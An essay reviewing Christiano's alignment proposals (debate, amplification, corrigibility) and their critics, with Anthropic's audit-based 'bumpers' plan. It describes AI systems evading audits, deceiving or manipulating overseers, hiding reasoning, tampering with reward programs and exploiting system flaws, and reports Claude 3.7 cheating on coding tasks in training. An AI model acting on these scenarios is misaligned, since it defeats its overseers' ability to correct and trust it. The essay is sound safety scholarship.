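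In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each system has a reason to expose the other's errors. Suppose one debater claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 5,120, and the other disagrees. The first must give subtotals for the two halves, the second picks the half it says is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half. After at most ten splits they have reached either a single number or a single addition, which the judge can check. Amplification would have worked through all 1,023 additions to reach the total. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described debate as an efficient way to get at much the same tree of questions that HCH contains.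 Christiano has said that he and Irving think the two methods are nearly equivalent, in that probably either both will work or neither will. They differ in who answers the subquestions, which is an independent copy of the model in amplification and a system with a position to defend in debate.

The mathematical case for debate models the human judge as an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If such a judge checks a single proposed answer, it can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. *AI safety via debate* proves that with two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to read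 only a few places in the transcript, a number that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. These theorems describe perfect play, which training may not produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore sets a stricter test, requiring correct answers on almost all questions whenever the game reaches a state where neither debater can gain by changing strategy.

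Recursive reward modelling extends RLHF. In ordinary reward modelling, one network learns to predict how people would score an output, and reinforcement learning then trains a second network, the agent, to earn high predicted scores. This fails when people cannot judge the output. The recursive version first trains simpler agents to help people judge parts of it. To score a transit design, a person might use one assistant that estimates construction costs and another that checks the passenger forecasts. The agent that learns from these scores can later help people judge something harder. Christiano thought the method fitted the general framework of iterated amplification, though he understood that its inventors had developed it mostly independently.

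## Why try to align the machine learning we already have?

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all begin with a network trained by gradient descent. Christiano defended this starting point in his November 2016 essay, arguing that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research.

### The argument of 2016

Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10 per cent because he knew of no convincing argument against it. Thirty years of research had also shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power did surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of "how to think". He thought that someone in 1990 who had to write down a concrete way that AGI might work could easily have given the same sort of system a 10 to 20 per cent chance.

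Christiano argued that if AGI is prosaic, meaning that building it involves no deep discovery about intelligence, people may already know what it looks like. He was answering those who say they will deal with the dangers of powerful AI once they know that. If AGI is prosaic, researchers who wait would mostly learn engineering details, such as which network design works best. Having the real system to experiment on might make them several times more efficient, but he did not think it would take them from having no idea how to proceed to having one.

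He also put a limit on what researchers could gain by waiting. Suppose the right alignment method depends entirely on a detail that nobody knows yet, and the most likely possibility has a probability of 25 per cent. Researchers who assume that possibility have a one in four chance of doing useful work. If they knew the detail, all their work would be useful, so each hour would be worth four times as much. In general, knowing the detail multiplies the value of an hour's work by at most 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely possibility.

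The possibility that advanced AI arrives early strengthens the case for working on prosaic AI. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth perhaps ten times as much if advanced AI arrives within 15 years as it is if advanced AI arrives later. If the chance of early arrival is only 20 per cent, the early case contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the expected value of an hour's work and the late case contributes 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 71 per cent of the value comes from the early case. He also thought that advanced AI was much more likely to be prosaic if it arrived early.

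The factor of ten is a rule of thumb based on diminishing returns. An extra hour of work adds more when people have done less on the problem already. The rule assumes the work can succeed in time. If alignment needs forty years of theory and the world has only fifteen years, extra hours achieve little.

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano did not see how anyone could be confident of this. Someone who claims that a problem is insoluble has to rule out every possible solution, including those nobody has thought of, and he knew of no argument that came close to doing this.

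He was right about the logic, but even if a solution exists, people may not find it until it is too late. Taylor also noticed that Christiano's own aim required a solution for every case, since he wanted to be able to align whatever AI technique was working best. People who develop principled AGI need to find only one good design, which may be far easier.

Christiano thought that if the problem were insoluble, it would be extremely important to know. Developers would then have to agree to deploy only systems weak enough to control. Anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and a few defectors might quickly overtake everyone else. He expected AI researchers to need very strong evidence before they seriously discussed such an agreement.

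### Solutions and obstructions

According to Taylor, Christiano's research method grew out of his experience that nearly every technical problem either has a workable solution or is impossible for a good reason. In her example from statistics, a model that learns to predict *y* from *x* can come with good guarantees if the new cases resemble the training cases. These guarantees no longer hold if the new cases are recognisably different, because two models can agree on every training case and disagree about the new ones, and the data can't settle which is right. Anyone who understands this can stop looking for a general guarantee and ask what extra assumption would help.

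Christiano applied the same approach to alignment. He looked for a full solution, meaning a recipe that takes the ingredients of an AI research programme, such as its hardware, network design and training algorithm, and produces an aligned system that performs about as well. When an attempt failed, he looked for a fundamental obstruction that would defeat every attempt of that kind. Finding one would show researchers which part of the goal to relax, and it might persuade developers to handle a technique with care. Taylor thought Christiano seemed so optimistic partly because he was pursuing the most ambitious goal until something ruled it out.

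The recipe also had to require little extra work, and Christiano wanted that work to grow more slowly than the project itself. If it grew with the square root of the project's size, a project of 1 million hours would need 1,000 extra hours and a project of 100 million would need 10,000, so alignment's share would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. If alignment always added 10 per cent, the larger project would need 10 million extra hours. He guessed that the extra work would grow slowly, but considered both outcomes quite plausible.

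Christiano already had a possible obstruction in mind, a translation system that predicts how highly a person would rate any translation and then searches for the one with the highest predicted rating. He admitted that there might be no way to match such a system safely, in which case his most ambitious goal was impossible.

Wei Dai expected neither a full solution nor a clean obstruction. He argued that efficient, aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible programs, so there is unlikely to be a deep reason why people cannot build one. But he expected them to take longer to build than unaligned AIs, for many "messy" reasons. For example, an AI that has to consult a human or work out complicated human values is harder to design, maintain and defend against attack than one that maximises paperclips. Dai also doubted that an obstruction would persuade anybody, because developers who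 learned that one design was impossible to align would assume that another would work. And even if researchers knew how to align technique A and technique B separately, they might not know how to align a system that combined them.

Christiano replied that he would work on A, then B, then the combination, starting with whatever developers seemed likely to use. He thought it would be enough to show that a particular research programme was dangerous. Its developers could then switch to a safer one, or carry on and accept that they needed other precautions.

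Dai's objection weakens the hope of persuading developers more than it weakens the research method, since researchers can learn from an obstruction that applies to only one kind of design. In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that clean algorithmic problems tend to be either impossible or fairly easy, while messier ones are less likely to be impossible but more likely to take a lot of work. He thought that if alignment proved really hard, the most likely reason would be that every clean version of the problem is impossible. He still saw at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment completely on paper, with no extra engineering effort. He thought MIRI's researchers would put that chance close to zero.

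In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a stricter version of his search. He takes a training method and tries to tell a story in which it goes badly wrong. If he can fill in the details without contradicting anything he knows about the world, he looks for another method. For training on human feedback, he imagined an AI that covertly gathers resources and uses them to stage a fiction that looks better to its human judges than anything it could really achieve. He thought this was "pretty likely eventually, but it's far from certain", which was enough for him to look for another method.

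The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has a similar plan. One of its researchers describes monitoring a network throughout training, detecting each piece of structure as it appears, and using these findings to estimate how likely the finished network is to fail catastrophically. The researcher hopes this would let developers train the network to lower that estimate without ever having seen a catastrophic failure. ARC has yet to show that the plan works on a powerful AI.

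### How big is the target?

Dewey preferred Christiano's side mainly because of an approach he called "learning to reason from humans". In most machine learning, a system can reach a good score by any route it finds. Dewey wanted developers to train systems directly to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. Such a system could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. He also hoped it could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before doing anything drastic.

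Dewey borrowed Christiano's argument that aligning current machine learning does not require the system to understand people perfectly. Even a system with the vaguest understanding of its user can guess that the user would not approve of being killed. Many interpretations of the user's wishes are wrong in some details but close enough that the system still asks what to do and avoids manipulation, so the user can correct the remaining errors. Christiano compared these good-enough behaviours to a massive crater around the right one, and wrote that we only need to land in it.

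Dewey was roughly 75 per cent confident that other research, and this approach especially, was more promising than HRAD. Considering HRAD alone, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version would significantly help people build aligned AI. He lowered this to 10 per cent after taking the alternatives into account.

Yudkowsky made an opposing argument, which Vanessa Kosoy recalls in her review of his disagreements with Christiano. If a rocket's designers overlook something important, the oversight is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more fuel-efficient. Human flourishing is also a narrow target, so what researchers don't know about AI should make them more worried.

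Christiano was unimpressed by the general argument that safe AI is hard to build because only a small fraction of possible AIs are safe. He told AI Impacts that only a tiny fraction of possible programs will do your taxes, yet people manage to find them. But people can check a tax return, and he acknowledged that developers may have no way to test whether an AI has done the right thing.

The crater and the rocket are about different mistakes. The crater argument is convincing if a system is already trying to follow its user's wishes and has learned them slightly wrong, but it gives no reason to expect that training will produce a system that is trying to follow them. In the discussion of Dewey's assessment, one commenter suggested that a powerful AI would almost certainly be able to model human preferences, and that the main difficulties would be its motivation and the reliability of its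 learning. Christiano thought a bad outcome was more likely to come from a mistake in the "underlying framework" than from a bad model of what people want.

Yudkowsky's argument is strongest there. As Kosoy points out, researchers do not know what conditions training data and loss must meet for a network to behave well in new situations. A method that looks safe in theory could therefore fail in ways its designers had no reason to expect.

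### Did AI turn out to be prosaic?

Christiano also wrote that if prosaic AGI was possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or between 2026 and 2036. This is more specific than his forecast of "more than 10 per cent", which is hard to refute.

Christiano has been largely right about how developers would build the leading systems. Researchers in 2016 already knew about pre-training and reinforcement learning, the main techniques that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, but it is a better way to arrange a network, not a new theory of how intelligence works. His definition allows for that kind of tinkering.

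In 2021, Christiano said on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that more than half of the progress people had recently noticed, and perhaps two thirds, came from doing the same things on a larger scale. Spending on the largest training runs was then doubling about twice a year. When Filan asked whether somebody might suddenly discover a "secret sauce" of intelligence, Christiano said that none of the candidates had persuaded him, and that a clever idea that improved results as much as a computer ten times larger would be exceptional.

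He was less accurate about the training method. In 2016 he expected developers would most likely train superhuman prosaic AI by reinforcement learning, because extending other methods that far would require new ideas. Developers instead trained networks to predict human writing first and used reinforcement learning afterwards. This is somewhat encouraging for the crater argument, since a network that can predict what people write has already learned a good deal about what they want.

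The leading systems of 2026 therefore fit the "prosaic" half of Christiano's definition. People still dispute whether they are AGI, or will become AGI without a new idea. Before these systems existed, Kosoy wrote that her theoretical work led her to think that humans have several key algorithmic properties that AI lacked, and that achieving them would probably take qualitative advances. Better test results would not settle the matter, because her claim is about how the systems work. In September 2026, Alliancy reported that Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, does not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence.

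*Foom & Doom 2* argues that AGI will use some of the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain, in a form of machine learning that nobody has invented yet. On this view, AGI would still learn from data, but methods for aligning today's networks might not work on it, because differences between kinds of machine learning matter a great deal for alignment. Christiano addressed this possibility in 2016, arguing that any AGI would probably use many of the same techniques as a prosaic one. That argument is weaker if the techniques not yet invented are also what make the system dangerous.

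Christiano told AI Impacts that prosaic AI was "about as bad as things would have gotten in terms of alignment", because developers would rely heavily on trial and error.

### Trial and error, with bumpers

At least one leading developer, Anthropic, has openly accepted that reliance. Its 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* describes an approach in which developers train a model with the best methods they have, then audit it in many ways, including by examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again. They continue to monitor the model after release. According to the essay, this thinking has already motivated major parts of Anthropic's safety research.

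The plan is for early AGI, with the abilities of a human expert in at least some important fields, and it has four premises:

- If such a system is misaligned enough to cause irrecoverable harm, some known technique can probably reveal this in time.
- Ordinary attempts to align it could plausibly fail.
- Existing methods such as RLHF can probably align it, at least under ideal conditions, without any deep breakthrough.
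- Researchers are unlikely to understand misalignment well enough in the short term to predict reliably whether a particular attempt will succeed.

The last premise amounts to giving up on theory for now. Anthropic would prefer to understand alignment thoroughly first, but says this could take many years, and that developers can't count on having that long because of competition and the lack of regulation. The essay predicts that the work will resemble today's machine learning engineering more than aerospace engineering, and concedes that this largely means doing without "highly-confident, principled arguments for safety".

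Anthropic therefore shares Christiano's assumption about what kind of AI developers will build, but not his hope of solving alignment in theory first. Its plan would fail the test in *My research methodology*, because it is easy to tell a consistent story in which a model evades every audit. Anthropic is betting that no model of roughly human ability could evade half a dozen good audits at once.

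The evidence was encouraging but limited. During the training of Anthropic's Claude 3.7, evaluations found signs that the model was cheating on programming tasks, and changes to the training partly fixed this. Thorough testing could plausibly have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment that Anthropic had seen as of 2025. But this record leaves out any misalignment that nobody caught, and the essay warns that the pattern may not continue.

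Repeated testing is also less reliable when aligned models are rare. Suppose the audits miss 1 per cent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, developers will need about two attempts to get one that passes, and it will be misaligned about 1 per cent of the time. If only one attempt in 1,000 produces an aligned model, they will need about 91 attempts, and the model that passes will be misaligned about 91 per cent of the time. The audits are equally good in both cases, so a long series of failures is a reason to distrust the eventual success. Anthropic suggests that developers with excellent and varied audits might repeat the process thousands of times without seriously weakening them, but that with only two or three audits and some bad luck, even a few attempts could end in failure.

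Anthropic expects the plan to start failing once AI systems reason much better than people do. Existing training methods will then be less likely to produce an aligned model, and a misaligned model may evade audits in ways no human tester would have thought of. Anthropic hopes that by then developers will have aligned systems of about human ability that can do much of the safety research.

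## Would amplification keep a powerful system aligned?

Yudkowsky wrote "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal" in March 2018, and MIRI published it that May with Christiano's replies inserted. His general complaint was that Christiano's answer to each difficulty tended to make another one worse. He could not find one consistent set of choices that made the whole scheme work, though he warned that he might have misunderstood it. Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real but disagreed about how hard they were and whether any rival approach avoided them.

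### How good does the copy have to be?

Yudkowsky thought amplification contained one really new idea, a way to avoid what he called the X-and-only-X problem. It is easy to reward an AI for doing X, but much harder to reward it for doing X and nothing else. Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can run each program and count its moves, but they can't easily tell whether it also uses the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer avoids this problem because it writes only what the programmer would have written.

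But training produces approximations, and their safety depends on how they differ from the original. Yudkowsky would have trusted an imitation of Christiano that was exactly like him except for an IQ five points lower. If we know only that people can't tell the imitation from a human, it could be doing anything that people can't detect.

He also argued that imitating something exactly takes more ability than the thing itself has. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people closely enough to be safe would therefore probably be smarter than any of them, and its developers would need a reason to trust it before they had completed even one round of amplification. A weaker AI would be less dangerous, but its imitation would be too rough to guarantee safety.

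The two had earlier discussed training a million different predictors and discarding any that disagreed with real people. Yudkowsky estimated what this would cost. Suppose the simulated organisation sends 10^15 messages, and a dishonest predictor can do its damage by corrupting 10^9 of them. It then needs to give false messages only one millionth of its probability. Each comparison with a real person lowers its odds against an honest predictor very slightly:

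odds after *n* comparisons = (1 − 10^(−6))^*n* ≈ e^(−*n*/1,000,000)

After 7 million comparisons, the odds have fallen to about 1 in 1,100. Yudkowsky doubled the number of comparisons to 14 million to allow for lucky guesses among a million predictors. Each comparison takes a person a day of thinking, so 14 million would take about 38,000 years of human time.

Christiano thought a cleverer method could probably remove each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of samples. But he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors anyway, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a safety method.

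Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. He hoped instead to solve two problems. The first, "informed oversight", is to enable a smarter overseer with some access to the trainee's thinking to recognise when an action has a harmful hidden purpose. The second is to find situations in which the trainee would behave very badly, or good evidence that there are none. If both were solved, an imperfect imitation might still make many mistakes, but it would not be working against anyone. He said that if either proved impossible to solve, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

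Yudkowsky was right about imitation, and Christiano largely conceded the point. The safety case therefore depends much more on what the overseer can detect than on how closely the model copies a person.

### Can people who work for a day do what an expert does?

The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The answers make sense, but the person understands none of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that this person couldn't use the room to order a dinner they would like. He called Christiano's organisation of short-lived helpers a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and worried that its members would have just as little influence over what the organisation did.

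Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the loss changes. Suppose each helper arrives knowing arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then stops work. He didn't see how such helpers could invent the method unless they were following the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. Their good intentions would then be useless, because nobody could tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

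Christiano's argument depended on combining the helpers without introducing a search for harmful results. He agreed that if well-meaning helpers ran such a search, "we're back to square one". He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and suggested testing this on simple tasks where the two sides' intuitions differed.

Yudkowsky also doubted that repetition would make the system smarter. He imagined a network that plays Go and improves its move a little if it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, and then run the second for another 200. This saves time, but if the first network eventually stops improving, so does the second, because neither gets outside information about which moves win.

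Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time to think. Yudkowsky would have trusted a civilisation of long-lived Christianos, but the scheme he had heard about gave each simulated person only a day, because month-long training examples would cost too much. The scheme was also supposed to start with agents less intelligent than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

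Much of human skill is also hard to put into words. A reader of Christiano's work asked how anyone could split up a creative insight, which seems to come from nowhere after months of thought. Christiano answered that amplification can learn such things through search. Suppose the task is to find a string of 20 binary digits that passes some test, out of about a million candidates. The system can begin with 10-digit problems, which have only 1,024 candidates, and train a model to recognise beginnings that don't lead to a solution. In the next round the model skips those beginnings, which makes longer strings feasible to search. AlphaZero learns to evaluate Go positions in much the same way.

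This is a good answer about capability, but it makes the safety problem worse. A search returns whatever passes the test, even if it passes for bad reasons, and Christiano said the difficult part was searching without introducing "malign optimization". As more of the system's capability comes from search, the good sense of the people in it does less to ensure its safety.

### Can an overseer check reasoning in small pieces?

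Showing each person only a little of the problem is supposed to protect them from manipulation. The analogy is to formal proof, where a checker can test every line against fixed rules without understanding the theorem. Kosoy objected that most reasoning isn't like this. People run experiments, build models that explain the results, and use those models to decide what to think about next. She argued that a long informal argument may introduce its own concepts and conventions, which a reader cannot learn from a small piece of it.

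An engineering report might contain the sentence "this effect is second-order, so we can neglect it." Whether that is correct depends on which effects the engineers treated as first-order and how accurate the answer has to be, so someone who sees only that sentence can't tell whether it is correct.

The reader could ask another copy for the context, but that copy has to summarise, and the reader has no independent way to tell whether it left out something important. Another critic of amplification made this point about the person at the top of the tree, who makes the largest decisions and depends most on summaries. By leaving things out, the copies could determine that person's conclusions without saying anything false.

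Protecting each worker may not protect the organisation either. A commenter argued that any arrangement flexible enough to answer general questions can probably carry out any computation, including one an attacker has hidden in the question. Hackers already do something similar when they make a legitimate program misbehave by running pieces of its code in a new order. Each worker might see only harmless instructions while the whole organisation ran a harmful program. William Saunders, who also worked on amplification, added that workers who see less may be worse at noticing such an attack. Kosoy noted that an AI could bypass the overseer by exploiting a flaw in the computer system it runs on.

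Her objection is strongest against the versions with the tightest security, in which a worker might see ten words at a time. Workers who can read whole documents should follow more of the argument, but they are also easier to manipulate. Kosoy thought Christiano was wrong to use formal proof as a model of reasoning in general, and she saw the same mistake in much of MIRI's research.

### Does the first learner already contain an inner optimiser?

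Natural selection selected only for reproductive success, yet it produced people, who care about many other things. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to produce systems that likewise care about things they weren't trained to pursue. He argued that a training process must search among hypotheses as complex as a human mind to predict complicated human judgements, and the one it finds may be a mind with its own goals. Developers would then have a hostile intelligence in their system before finishing one step of amplification.

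In a 2017 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that a large enough opaque system would be deadly. But he didn't think developers had to confront one all at once. Before they try to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199, which can help oversee the smarter one. Gradient descent changes a network gradually, so the gap between the best aligned overseer and the system in training should always be small. The first helper in the chain would be well below human level, like the AI of the time.

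Buck Shlegeris, who worked with Christiano on the 2018 experiments, guessed Yudkowsky would reply that an overseer with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but nobody would have an aligned one. On this view, even the first useful helper would have to come from a learner powerful enough to produce inner optimisers, and a competitor might skip the sequence and build the more powerful system directly. Christiano answered that anyone who believed this should say exactly which tasks existing systems could not help with, so that others could check.

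Even if the gap is small, an overseer may be unable to find a rare but catastrophic flaw. Christiano's plan was to have the amplified overseer search repeatedly for an input that would make the trainee behave badly. Suppose each search misses such a flaw 10 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that six searches all miss it is 0.1^6, or one in a million. An overseer that is only fairly reliable could therefore provide strong assurance.

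A commenter objected that an overseer could be good at testing trainees on average and still fail on the one trainee that mattered. Christiano replied that the overseer would spend about half its training on testing the current trainee, so an overseer that was bad at this could not perform well on average. This rules out a blind spot only if the overseer can learn the task. If the trainee hides its flaw in a way the overseer cannot understand, more searching will not help. Christiano accepted that the approach would fail if nobody could train a model to do this testing.

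Yudkowsky thought a trained network could be dangerous without having hidden goals. He expected it to do mostly what its developers trained it to do, with odd exceptions that he called "squiggles". Image classifiers already had such exceptions, since changes to a picture that a person would hardly notice could make them badly wrong. A powerful system creates unusual situations by its own actions, so it would keep running into these exceptions.

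Christiano proposed continuing to train the system on any unusual situations it produced. Most errors would then be temporary, and only irreversible ones would need special treatment. He hoped developers could train the system to stay well away from anything that might be irreversible. Another commenter doubted that they could separate avoiding irreversible mistakes from the rest of the system's job. If people rely on an AI to prevent a nuclear war, for example, almost any serious error of judgement could be irreversible.

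The argument about small gaps is a good answer to the worry that a human would have to confront a superintelligence alone. But it assumes that the previous model is aligned, which is what the induction is supposed to establish. Christiano didn't show how to tell whether the first useful model contains an inner optimiser, though Yudkowsky didn't prove that it would.

Christiano thought most of these problems would afflict any approach that used machine learning. Working on decision theory or logical uncertainty looked to him "like procrastinating on the key difficulties", unless researchers planned to avoid large-scale machine learning. He thought avoiding it would be a very serious handicap. Yudkowsky could not point to any MIRI paper that would align an AGI, and he recommended that donors give Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

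### Does corrigibility correct itself?

If every round introduces small errors, a long series could drift far from what people want. Christiano argued that a corrigible system would help correct the drift. His 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses the word broadly for an AI that helps people find and fix its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. An AI that simply pursues a slightly wrong idea of what its operator wants will build successors with the same error. A corrigible AI knows that the operator would want the error fixed, so it will build successors that are closer to what the operator wants.

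Christiano therefore described corrigibility as a broad basin of attraction. An AI that starts anywhere in the basin should move towards the bottom, which makes small initial errors much less dangerous than they would be if the AI had to start at exactly the right point.

Suppose each round of amplification adds 2 units of error. Without correction, the total after ten rounds is 20. If the system and its operators remove half of the accumulated error after every round, the error left after each correction stays below 2, no matter how many rounds there are.

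Amplification keeps a powerful system aligned only if the AI accepts correction for the right reason. An AI that shares its operator's long-term goals might accept correction because it serves those goals. But if its version of the goals is slightly different, it will work against the operator as soon as the difference matters. Christiano wanted an AI that does what the operator wants at that moment, so it turns off when somebody presses the off button.

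Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility might have a core simpler than human values as a whole. But he didn't expect training on human examples to find it, because he thought deference was an unnatural way for a mind to work. He compared it to a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number. Such a mind is possible, but since 51 is 3 × 17, ordinary arithmetic would keep leading it back to the truth. Similarly, he could imagine a person of average intelligence who had learned to defer to aliens that eat babies, but he doubted that the deference would last if this person became vastly more intelligent and able to rewrite their own mind.

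Christiano replied that people would supervise the AI's individual steps of reasoning, so corrigibility would be part of how it thought rather than a separate principle it could reconsider as it became smarter. He also argued that inventing a clever deception is harder than recognising one, so any AI that can invent one should be able to recognise one.

He later suggested that animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection. He thought that if the smartest and friendliest people had carefully bred humans for friendliness and corrigibility, these traits would plausibly last well beyond present human abilities. Kosoy objected that breeders could start with friendly humans, who already exist, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start with.

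*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* makes a critique that applies whether or not deference is natural. It compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and preparing for that takes a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. AI developers lack an equivalent theory, and they often respond to bad behaviour by training against examples of it, which may hide the symptom without removing the cause.

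In the calculation above, suppose a tenth of each round's new error doesn't show up in any test. The visible error left after each correction still stays below 2, but the hidden error grows by 0.2 a round and reaches 20 after 100 rounds. A corrigible AI would report the hidden error if it knew about it, but it is also guessing how it will behave once it is more capable and has thought harder about its own goals.

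The critique concludes that this way of developing AGI is "near guaranteed to fail", which is much stronger than the argument supports. The estimate comes from imagining flawed designs that would pass every test, and the writer admits that someone who sets out to invent such flaws may overestimate the risk. The weaker conclusion, that iteration only fixes what somebody can see, is hard to dispute. Christiano himself granted that learned corrigibility can't be relied on to protect against failures of the learning process that produced it.

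Max Harms, another researcher, agrees with Christiano that the basin exists but doesn't expect an AI to end up in it just because developers trained it to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Christiano had estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that people could define a clean concept of corrigibility in advance and that it would be important in analysing AI systems.

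### What does safety cost?

A network that learns by imitation has to predict everything about a person's answer, including the parts that don't matter. The usual loss for one prediction is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to what the person wrote. A network split evenly between "colour" and "color" loses 1 bit, the same as one split evenly between two contradictory claims. Kosoy argued that becoming good at a task by imitation therefore takes far more resources than training a well-designed agent directly on the task.

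She acknowledged that the success of large language models had partly vindicated imitation. Developers then improve those models with reinforcement learning, and amplification could also improve them. But the improved model no longer simulates a person, so the safety argument for imitation no longer applies.

One commenter concluded that amplification could be aligned if it split tasks into small enough steps, or could perform as well as other AI if it didn't, but could not do both. A good translator, for example, relies on a feeling for the language that small written steps may not capture. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular techniques, such as the kind of learning used in AlphaZero, and that learning skills from people raised different problems, which he didn't expect to have clean solutions. This is a reasonable limit for a research project, but a company choosing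 between two translation systems will choose the one that translates better.

Evan Hubinger of MIRI brought the questions of safety and cost together in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He assessed each proposal on four tests:

- **Outer alignment:** if a model really pursued its training objective, would people like what it did?
- **Inner alignment:** will training produce a model that pursues that objective?
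- **Training competitiveness:** could a team with a reasonable lead afford the training without losing its lead?
- **Performance competitiveness:** could the finished system do the work that people want from advanced AI?

The table gives his 2020 assessment of two forms of amplification, one in which the model imitates the amplified human and one in which it tries to win that human's approval.

| Test | Imitation | Approval |
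|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Depends on whether HCH is aligned. The ideal limit contains only people, which should make it easier to control. | Much harder to establish. The ideal limit also contains models that may learn to game the approval they seek. |
| Inner alignment | Depends on whether the overseer can detect or prevent deception. | Has the same problem, and also rewards the model for fooling people. More helpful models might make better overseers, though. |
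| Training competitiveness | Probably good for intellectual work and poor for fine physical control. Fails if models rarely pass inspection. | Possibly better, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. Models that obscure their reasoning could make inspection harder. |
| Performance competitiveness | Good if people can always break a hard task into easier ones. Fails if the work needs flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. | Could use ideas that no person would have had, or be misled by ideas that only sound good. |

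Hubinger's main hope for inner alignment was that an overseer could check for a simpler property than deception, and he suggested myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to HCH's answer, without considering the answer's effects. It therefore has no incentive to deceive anyone now for later gain.

He also considered training the model throughout to reduce the overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. This might prevent deception from developing, whereas occasional inspections have to catch a model that may already be hiding something. But the model might instead learn to look safe by making its reasoning harder to read.

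Neither the imitation version nor the approval version of amplification clearly passed all four tests. Imitation had the stronger case for outer alignment, while approval perhaps had the stronger case for competitiveness. Amplification therefore faced the same trade-off between safety and competitiveness that Kosoy described.

### Approval-directed agents without amplification

Christiano wanted amplification partly to build approval-directed agents, which Arbital defines as agents that take whatever action the user would most approve of. Arbital groups them with imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take, and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer. Christiano called all three "act-based" because they focus on the user's short-term preferences.

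These preferences are meant to be formed on reflection, not in haste. *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection* uses AlphaZero to explain the difference. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game, and its immediate preference is the move its network suggests at once. Its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a lot of search. In Christiano's scheme, amplification would supply the reflection.

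In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, a long-standing sceptic of amplification, tried to save the idea of approval-directed agents without relying on amplification. His *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* starts from a comparison by Abram Demski. An agent whose goal is to get a high number from a scoring program could do so by editing the program. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge its plans with the current program, which gives a low score to a plan to tamper with it.

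An agent that seeks a high rating from a person has an incentive to deceive or manipulate that person. Suppose a deceived supervisor would rate the agent's work 10 out of 10 tomorrow. An agent that maximises tomorrow's rating will choose deception. An approval-directed agent instead goes by the supervisor's rating of the plan today, before any deception has happened, and that rating is zero.

Demski saw two difficulties. First, nobody can judge the billions of plans that a powerful AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned model of its supervisor, and this model may be wrong. Second, the model is limited to what the supervisor knows, so it can't evaluate a plan for a technology based on concepts that the supervisor has never heard of.

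Christiano's work on amplification offered answers to both, but Byrnes doesn't think they would work. He expects amplified systems to be too weak to matter much to either the danger from superintelligence or its solution, partly because he doesn't believe a system can learn by imitation how to keep learning. A commenter replied that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that this cast doubt on arguments that such systems must remain weak. This is some evidence against a low limit on what today's training methods can achieve, but it doesn't show that repeated amplification would get as far or produce an aligned system.

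Byrnes draws his own suggestion from human psychology. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest and admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval but doesn't want to get it by tricking him, because Alex imagines Hugh disapproving as soon as the trick comes to mind. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a generally intelligent mind can work roughly the way approval-directed agents are supposed to.

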